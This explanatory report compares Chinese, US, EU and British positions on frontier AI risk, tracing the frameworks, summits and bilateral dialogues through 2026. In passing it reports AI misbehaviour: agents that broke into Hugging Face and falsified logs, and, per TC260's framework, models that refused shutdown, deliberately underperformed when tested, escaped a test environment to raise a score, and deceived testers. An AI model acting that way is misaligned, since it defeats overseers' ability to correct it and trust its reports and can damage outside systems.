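# Where Chinese and Western positions on frontier AI risk agree and where they conflict

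## Frontier risk, the parties, and how agreement is judged

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these large models on vast amounts of text and other data, and the models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known ones, and their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. The governments of China, the United States, the European Union and Britain have all endorsed statements that such systems could cause very great harm, and the American and Chinese governments have discussed the danger directly since 2024. It is harder to tell how far they agree on what the danger is, and whether their statements lead to action.

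### What counts as a frontier risk

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from frontier AI, and it can arise in three ways.

The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to hurt others. The usual example is a person without laboratory training who asks a model how to make a chemical weapon and gets instructions that work.

Loss of control means that AI acts outside what people can direct, correct or stop. This has already happened on a small scale. In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to a Reuters account repeated by Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. The agents ran on OpenAI models in what was meant to be a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide what they had done. People worry about this kind of behaviour,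 though the term "frontier risk" implies a far larger scale.

Military use covers harm that results when armed forces delegate judgements to machines. For example, a commander with minutes to decide might accept a system's mistaken advice to strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described this kind of reliance in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but conceded that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or escalate a war.

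Experts define frontier AI and its risks differently. In November 2026, a group led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body that grew out of China's yearly internet gathering at Wuzhen. They count specialised models, agents and robots as frontier AI too, and they set no threshold of computing power. One of their five areas of risk is "catastrophic and existential risks", which consists chiefly of loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They judge crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing for now, because those already do damage. They call military AI important but do not cover it.

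### Who speaks for each side

In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the overall policy and the ministries work out the details. The party's Central Committee resolved in July 2024 to set up oversight systems for AI safety. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, noted that the resolution left open whether a new institution would be responsible for the oversight.

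The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. Its North American department led the Chinese team at the first government talks with the United States on AI, supported by the technical ministries, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The newsletter reads this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the relationship. By September 2026 AI had moved onto the agenda of Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with Washington on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The commerce ministry is involved mainly through chips. In November it joined the foreign ministry in opposing new American limits on remote access to advanced processors.

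The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues binding rules for companies. Providers of AI services that can sway public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical requirements, including what a provider has to test before release. Among state-linked institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs safety benchmarks. The laboratories publish white papers and model reports. Chinese scientists also express their own views, most visibly in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series (unofficial talks among scholars, scientists or former officials of different countries).

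No single body sets the West's position. A Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the lead US official on relations with China. Under President Biden, the National Security Council and the State Department led on AI. The Commerce Department issues chip rules, though the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the latest one. The Trump administration's official documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute and a smaller American counterpart inside the Commerce Department test models. Companies publish frontier safety policies, which commit them to test for dangerous capabilities and to act when a model crosses a threshold. Some scientists, executives and individual legislators call for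 a pause or a ban, but their calls don't commit any government.

A statement should be judged by who would have to act on it. A regulation from the Cyberspace Administration binds every company in its scope. A leader's remark in an official readout binds nobody in law, but officials below him take their direction from it, and a foreign government can hold him to it. An article by a scholar at a state-linked institute is weaker evidence, because it may preview a policy or merely float one, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law with a new central AI agency. Their draft shows that such an agency can be proposed in Beijing, but not whether the leadership wants one. A scientists' statement commits only its signatories, though they may understand the systems better than any ministry and can move faster. At a Beijing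 meeting of the International Dialogues, scientists from both countries listed autonomous replication and the deception of regulators as red lines, behaviours that they declared unacceptable in advance.

Reports on the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 show how easily sources of different weight get mixed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes both the official readout and comments by Wu Xinbo, a professor at Fudan University, but only the readout represents the state's position. A day later, Bessent told an American television channel that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA pointed out that no written statement after the talks contains this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks that AI always remain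 under human control but does not mention armed forces. The claim therefore rests on one side's spoken account, which is better evidence than a commentator's guess but much weaker than a joint text.

Most of the record of the 2023 and 2024 contacts comes from Siddiqui and colleagues and from Geopolitechs. The record for 2026 comes from Xinhua's dispatches, Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

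| Date | Official contact |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Britain: China, the United States, the EU and others sign a declaration on AI risk |
| November 2023 | San Francisco: Biden and Xi agree on government talks about AI |
| March 2024 | United Nations: the General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on safe AI, which China co-sponsors |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva: first US–China government talks on AI |
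| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit: China stays out of the governments' statement; Zhipu AI joins the companies' pledges |
| November 2024 | Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit: China signs the closing statement; the United States and Britain do not |
| May 2026 | Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start a government dialogue on AI |
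| 20 September 2026 | New York: Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI; Washington proposes an incident alert system |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington: Trump and Xi agree on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet; Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks |

### Four levels of agreement

Agreement between two governments can mean that they use the same words, that they mean the same thing by those words, that they take matching measures at home, or that they adopt a joint measure and can check each other's compliance.

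In September 2026, for example, the White House and Xinhua both announced a channel for communicating about incidents. The wording nearly matches, with "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI-related incidents" in the Chinese one, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Common meaning would require both governments to have the same events in mind, and American analysts who spoke to VOA already differed slightly on which events those were. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought of serious accidents, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital by mistake, while his colleague Melanie Sisson also counted deliberate attacks. Matching measures at home would mean that both governments require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, which Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, regards as a precondition for the channel. The fourth level is reached only when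 one side sends a notice and the other can check it against its own evidence, such as records from the attacked server.

The levels need not come in this order. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that outside observers found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for frontier risks had moved closer to American and British ones and shared methods with them, even though the countries' regulations had not converged. Agreement at this one laboratory had partly reached the third level without much help from the first.

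### Measuring the overlap in documents

Siddiqui and colleagues made the main attempt to measure agreement between China and the United States. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These were laws and regulations, standards, party documents, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They kept to national-level texts, mostly from 2023 or later, but went back to 2021 where there was little material. They made an exception for two scholars' drafts of Chinese AI laws.

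Researchers fluent in both languages then read every document line by line in the original. They labeled each relevant passage with a risk, a way of governing AI, or both, using a list of categories adapted from an archive at Georgetown University. They added categories for dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for safety. They labeled 430 passages in all, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers independently rated how far the countries overlapped in each category, then talked through their differences until they agreed. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides. "Moderate" meant some common understanding with identifiable differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

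| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI for safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Developing governance institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration |
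| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Seven of the eight risks, all except privacy, had at least moderate overlap. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the strong and moderate categories, so they do not explain the privacy rating. The two countries were further apart on how to govern AI, with overlap rated weak on five of thirteen approaches.

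Agreement on frontier risk is weaker than the count suggests. The two risk categories rated strong concern ordinary product quality, meaning whether users can find out how a system works and whether it does its job without failing. Misuse and loss of control fall almost entirely under one category, dangerous capabilities, and its "moderate" rating combines very different levels of agreement. The researchers saw quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found some Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and escape from human oversight, but far more American discussion of these risks.

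Even where both sides named the same danger, they often tested for different things. CAICT's benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, so the test was whether a model produced forbidden text. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI framed the danger as uplift, meaning how much more a system helps a person do harm than other tools, such as an internet search, would. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, for instance by helping with many harmless-looking steps. In terms of the four levels, the 2024 documents often used the same word but with only partly the same meaning.

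The study relied on review and discussion and did not calculate an inter-coder statistic, the usual measure of how often separate coders agree on a label beyond what chance would produce. Readers therefore cannot know whether another team would have rated cybersecurity, for example, as strong or weak.

The collection also has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, but the difference in who wrote them matters more. By the paper's counts, 115 of the 241 Chinese passages come from companies, while 161 of the 189 American ones come from the federal executive, above all from Biden's order. The study therefore largely compares what Chinese firms write with what the Biden administration wanted. The researchers argue that company texts are worth using because firms sit on standards bodies and show how rules work in practice. That is fair, but a Tencent white paper still carries less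 weight than a presidential order.

The comparison leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own public. This guards against counting diplomatic courtesy as agreement. It also means that the Bletchley text and the UN resolution do not affect the ratings, and neither the European Union nor Britain appears.

The last limit is the age of the texts. In January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had supplied much of the American side of the comparison. The Chinese texts were changing too. During 2024, TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its safety standard for generative AI, then dropped the mention from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect some continuity in American policy on technical standards, chip controls and talks with Beijing, which the events of 2026 have broadly confirmed. Later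 work does not update the comparison. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers 684 federal documents with activity up to January 2026, but no Chinese ones. It found that most documents that mention a given risk treat it in little detail, which is a reason for caution with any method that starts from mentions.

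## The Chinese government's position

Chinese leaders and ministries have set out their position on AI in initiatives, plans and speeches since October 2023. They have repeatedly said that governments should pursue development and security together, that AI must stay under human control, that every country has an equal right to develop and use the technology, and that the United Nations should be at the centre of international rule-making. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so a single phrase can cover a model that malfunctions, a hacker who steals data and a threat to the state.

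### The argument in its own terms

A few companies in a few countries build the most capable models, but an accident or attack can harm people in any country. Chinese officials conclude that a handful of governments should not write the rules for everyone. According to the United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres similarly told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, and that every nation needs a say.

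The claim to equal rights follows from the same concern. If the countries that lead in AI also decided who may have advanced systems, they could make their lead permanent, and poorer countries would share the risks but get little of the benefit. At the same conference, Xi warned against creating a new "historical injustice" of this kind, according to extracts in Oman Observer's *AI development can't be a solo performance by a single country* (2026).

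Officials treat human control as a condition for everything else, because people will accept AI widely only if it remains a tool they can trust. They also hold that safety measures help development. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) argues that early action against risks better supports innovation. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision and correct mistakes without immediate punishment.

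The Chinese government's position is least clear on what should happen when development and security conflict. The government calls innovation and development the first priority, and in the same sentence calls the prevention of risk the starting point and the goal. An official deciding whether to delay a powerful but poorly understood model could cite either half of that sentence.

### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 plan

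Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. This short statement of principles already contains all four ideas. In it, Xi also opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral measures to cut other countries off from AI supply chains. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that regulation must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". His remark is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

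The Initiative did not list particular risks or explain how to deal with them. TC260 took on that work, and on 9 September 2024 it published the AI Safety Governance Framework with China's national computer emergency response team. The framework sorts AI risks into types and matches them with technical and managerial countermeasures. Its introduction presents it as a way to implement the Initiative (*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024, English copy circulated by the European standards project SESEC). The framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

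The first version described two main types of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example from biased data or models whose reasoning nobody can explain. Application risks come from how people use it. Its list of risks covered the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the loss of human control, and the misuse of open-source models.

Premier Li Qiang developed the international side of China's position at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, where the organisers released the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The US government had published its own AI plan two days earlier, which emphasised American leadership in setting standards. The Chinese plan has thirteen points and names the UN as the main channel for AI governance (English text in Geopolitechs, 2025). Most of the points concern infrastructure, data, energy and help for developing countries. One point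 is devoted to safety, and none specifically addresses the most capable models or the danger of weapons.

The plan included some practical steps that the Initiative lacked. It proposed that countries share information about threats, set up emergency response mechanisms and recognise each other's safety-testing platforms. It also backed an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, both under the UN. On the same occasion, Li proposed a new international body, which became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year later.

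In September 2025 TC260 issued version 2.0 of its framework. It added a third type of risk, derivative risks, which affect society indirectly, such as effects on jobs and ethics. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes. In this version, the seriousness of a risk depends on where people use a system, how many use it and how capable it is.

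### The Shanghai speech and statement of July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this mattered because outsiders had seen only summaries of his fullest remarks on AI. He had made those remarks in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body.

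He made four proposals, on open innovation, risk, respect for different cultures, and global governance. On risk, he asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Much of this closely repeated what he had said at a Politburo session in April 2025. In Shanghai he was also addressing foreign governments, and he spoke openly of AI getting out of control, apparently for the first time.

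The conference ended with a chair's statement, which Jiemian published in full as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, but the statement is the host's own summary and does not bind them. It is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what the delegates accepted. Three of its fifteen points cover frontier risk in more depth than the 2025 plan did.

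In point 8, the chair wrote that progress in frontier models could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The reasoning is that a model good enough at finding software flaws can also help someone attack the computers that run a power grid or a payment system. The wording comes from UN talks on cybersecurity, so the point treats the danger largely as hacking. The chair then asked the world's leading AI companies to carry out research "with prudence", give their models the necessary guardrails, and deploy frontier models safely. This is close in spirit to a frontier safety policy, but it sets no test, threshold or date, and it leaves the companies to judge what prudence requires.

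Under point 9, agents should have defined decision-making authority and limits on their behaviour, and there should be ways to trace their actions and raise an alert. The chair also wanted agents to have built-in security, since a filter around an agent may fail once the agent can use tools and act on other systems. The Cyberspace Administration released a separate initiative on the global governance of agents at about the same time. According to Johanna Costigan of DigiChina, one section of it concerns respect for diverse models of governance, which suggests common aims with different national rules.

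In point 10, the chair called on countries to prevent terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from abusing AI, and to set up global crisis management and emergency response. The point does not name biological or chemical weapons, but it leaves more room for cooperation with Washington than most of the statement. Bessent later suggested that the US–China dialogue could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

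Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, is more sceptical, describing the conference as a way for Beijing to pursue leadership of global AI governance outside Western institutions. None of the Western executives and former officials who had been its best-known guests in earlier years came in 2026. Their absence weakens any claim that the statement reflects a consensus with the West, though Guterres gave an opening address.

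### Version 3.0 of the safety framework

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0发布* (2026), the official notice on Xinhua's website, research bodies under the Cyberspace Administration drafted it with outside institutes and companies, and the regulator guided the work. The framework covers frontier risk in more detail than the other texts described here.

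The document says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and it adds separate headings for agents, robots and AI-enabled cyberattacks. It describes models that refused to shut down when told to stop, or that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. It also describes a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to raise its score, a case that resembles the break-in at Hugging Face. The document relies on industry reports for these cases and gives no results from Chinese laboratories.

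The Chinese government also says AI might improve itself so quickly that people can no longer foresee or control its course. It asks only for attention and vigilance on this, but proposes research towards shared international principles on catastrophic risks.

The appendix on agents is more practical. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, describes it as recommending that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve its high-risk actions, and the operator should cancel its credentials when it is retired. The commentary compares this to how a firm hires, supervises and dismisses staff. These controls would limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, but they do less about a model that hides its abilities during testing, a risk the document also describes.

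### The clause against "overstretching" national security

After calling for human control in his Shanghai speech, Xi said countries should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not place one country's security above that of others. He did not criticize any country by name.

The main target is American chip policy, as version 3.0 of the framework makes fairly plain. Its list of inherent risks includes "certain countries" that use technological monopoly and export controls to cut off supplies, close to entries on faulty chips and insecure software components. The concern is that Chinese developers could suddenly lose access to chips, software, tools and services. In this view, export controls are one of the hazards of AI and cannot count as a response to them.

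The strongest argument for the clause is about trust. East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* quotes Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who says that geopolitical abuse of the concept of security has made countries less willing to cooperate on security standards and risk assessment. If she is right, controls intended to make the world safer also damage the cooperation needed for safety.

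Supporters of the controls reply that the danger depends on which country leads in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. If so, denying China advanced chips protects everyone and is worth the damage to trust. The disagreement is about whether China and the United States could trust each other enough to cooperate if the controls were lifted, which neither side can show in advance.

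Beijing also uses the concept of security broadly. The OhmyNews commentary notes that the risks in version 3.0 include illegal content that threatens the state's ideological security, and "cognitive warfare", the manipulation of what people believe. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open-source models, but cannot tell whether the motive is safety or a fear of losing know-how. A restriction meant to protect know-how would look much like the practice Xi objected to.

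The clause does not appear in the chair's statement. The closest passage is a milder request to keep supply chains stable and let companies from all countries compete fairly. A text written on behalf of such a large gathering may have needed softer wording. Foreign governments can therefore support the Shanghai statement without taking China's side on chips.

### The response to calls for a slowdown

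On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development and for cooperation with China to achieve it. He also used it to ask Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 14 September Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times' report, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, has "threat narratives" instead of "fearmongering". A Global Times editorial, which carries less weight than the ministry's words, called the essay a Cold War playbook.

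The ministry gave a fuller and calmer answer the next day. Guo said that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to regulate it with care and to strengthen the safeguards that keep it from getting out of control (English wording from ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). He added that no single country or company can find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. He cited the new framework as evidence of China's work on safety.

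Guo was also asked, in the same question, how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. He spoke of misuse in general and did not mention biological weapons. *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (邵 and 吴, 2026), the Xinhua report, prints both the question and his reply.

The ministry did not say in either statement whether China would slow down. Guo accepted that fast progress calls for stronger safeguards, but he did not accept that a few American companies should set the pace. The American government had also made no proposal for him to consider. Trump had already played down the idea of slowing down, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty for Beijing by asking what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help on frontier safety but also restricts its access to computing power. A pause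 that kept the present distribution of chips would leave China behind for as long as it lasted.

The tone changed after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. On 28 September Guo described the new dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for AI governance. He still gave the UN the central role, so in the official view the bilateral talks supplement the multilateral process.

### What binds companies in China

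Most of the documents best known abroad impose no legal duty on Chinese developers. The binding rules are older and narrower, and mainly cover services offered to the public.

| Document | Force inside China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Binding | Public services that can sway opinion: registration and a security assessment before release |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding | General provisions on monitoring, assessing and supervising AI risks |
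| Basic security standard for generative AI (April 2025) | Recommended | Tests for 31 risks, mostly in content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Guidance | Ten types of incident and four levels of severity |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Guidance | A wide range of risks, with weapons and loss of control among them |
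| Industry safety commitments (December 2024, July 2025) | Voluntary | Safety assessment before release, continued testing, attention to misuse in "frontier fields" |
| Global Initiative, Action Plan and Shanghai statement | Diplomacy | Principles for governments and companies worldwide |

Under the Interim Measures, a provider must pass an assessment showing that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and works reliably before it can launch its service. The Measures do not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own research, although a dangerous system could cause harm before any public launch.

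Although the standard is only recommended, it has influence because it turns the aims of the Measures into concrete tests. Version 3.0 of the framework may also gain some force in this way. According to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026), another South Korean commentary, the Cyberspace Administration uses the framework to classify risks in security assessments and consults it when companies file their models. Agents that can use other software would then face stricter review than programs that only write text. The commentary cites no rule for this and acknowledges that the framework sets no deadline for compliance.

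When the new framework came out, Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, acknowledged gaps in China's testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, he says that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for hidden backdoors in open-source components, and for how well a model's safety guardrails hold. Testing guardrails bears directly on misuse, since they stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

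### Whether requirements will follow the words

The main reason to doubt the Chinese position is that officials now describe frontier risk in strong terms while the rules still require little of frontier model developers. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote after the Shanghai conference that China emphasised the safety of applications and imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. The paper on frontier safety policies similarly finds that the regulations mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures and do not require tests for catastrophic risks.

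The industry's priorities add to the doubt. According to the second OhmyNews commentary, Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised $5 billion, partly to build a fully autonomous learning system. Its founder, Tang Jie, suggested that safety discussions may remain low-level until models reach true general intelligence. TC260 had just listed self-improving AI as a cause for concern, but the framework does not require Zhipu to report or stop such work.

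Others see a real shift in 2026, and Lu called it subtle but meaningful. She noted that leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of their remarks, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and spoke about it at more length at a national science conference a few days earlier. She links this to the progress of Chinese models. Officials could treat safety as a distant problem while the models lagged, but now that they are close to the frontier, the danger is nearer and foreign customers want evidence that China takes it seriously. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

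Arcesati is more cautious about the motive, because "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about AI pursuing aims of its own. Version 3.0, which appeared after these comments, describes models that deceive their testers, which suggests that officials at least understand that problem. But the description is in guidance, and the binding Measures still deal mainly with content and reliability.

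China's leadership could close this gap quickly if it chose to. The second OhmyNews commentary argues that an American slowdown would depend on agreement among companies, while Beijing can restrain its developers without their consent. The Cyberspace Administration can already do this through the registration system. Lu and Schaefer would have much stronger evidence for a shift if the regulator required developers to test models for loss of control and the ability to assist with weapons, and refused to register any model that crossed a stated threshold.

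## The positions of the United States, the European Union and Britain

China's internet regulator can refuse to register a model. The United States and the European Union disagree on whether a government should have such power over frontier AI, and Britain has put off the decision. The Trump administration treats American leadership as the main protection against frontier risk and leaves safety measures to the companies. The EU places legal duties on developers. Britain has a government institute that tests models, but no law requires companies to submit them.

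### From Biden's reporting rules to Trump's Action Plan

President Biden's administration tried to learn what frontier models could do before their public release. His executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which in August 2024 reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to their new models. In October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum, NSM-25, on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. His administration also joined international statements such as the Bletchley declaration.

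When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he also told officials to undo the measures that followed from it. The Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and the interests of American companies.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its three parts cover faster innovation, more data centres and electricity, and international diplomacy and security. The plan keeps more of the earlier safety work than its tone suggests. It directs the renamed centre to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It also directs money to research on how models reach their answers and how people can control them.

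The larger change was in policy towards other countries. The plan criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called on American officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made a similar argument at a summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says he rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", which allies would build with American technology.

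### Leadership as the safeguard

Officials and their supporters have made separate arguments for this policy that are stronger together. They argue that the country with the most capable models learns about their dangers first, and can use those models to find and repair weaknesses in banks and power grids before criminals or rivals find them. They say a treaty offers less protection, because a government that keeps to a limit may fall behind one that secretly ignores it.

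In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk that America faces on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised officials to doubt that guardrails they cannot enforce or verify would meaningfully constrain China. He wanted Trump to judge the September summit by whether Beijing had kept its earlier promises, and cited slow Chinese purchases of soybeans as a reason for caution.

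A lead over China does nothing to prevent an accident at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. A lead could give the United States time for careful testing, but Trump's orders mostly treat it as a reason to go faster. The lead may also be temporary. Harding cites analysts who give the United States 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If they are right, the United States will need some other protection after that, and an agreement with Beijing might be harder to get once China has caught up.

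### The order and memorandum of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump brought back a form of government testing. The official text of Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works through a head start for defenders:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, runs classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
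2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems early.
4. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence or permit. It has no procedure for cases where the NSA finds a model too dangerous to release. It defines danger only by cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

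Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, worried that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. The earlier draft had a 90-day review period. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the period shrank after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

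Trump's new order and the Biden review he abolished both let the government see powerful models before the public does, so PPC Land considers their logic identical. However, Biden required companies to report on a wide range of dangers, while Trump asks for access to the model itself. Testers can learn much more from that access than from a company's report, but Trump asks for it only to test for one danger, and companies can decline.

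Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the scheme works. In September, three months after the order, the voluntary framework was still confidential, and a group of advocacy organisations wrote to Trump to ask him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The secrecy also makes it harder for Chinese officials to compare their tests with American ones, because the American cyber benchmark is classified.

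Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that replaced Biden's NSM-25. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and tells agencies to give their staff the best commercial models without delay. He accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight.

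The memorandum also requires that the agencies' AI be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. Xi could accept that definition. But the requirement applies only to systems that American security agencies use, not to a company's own research. It is also partly meant to ensure that no company or adversary can switch off or alter a system that American forces depend on. TC260's framework reflects a similar concern about foreign suppliers.

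Analysts in the United States and China both noticed a change in US policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a more cautious, custodial approach after companies had been given a fairly free hand. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the shift named in its title. The Fudan interpretation fits the policy texts better, because their caution extends only to national security threats.

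### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure that its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor check that these controls work, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

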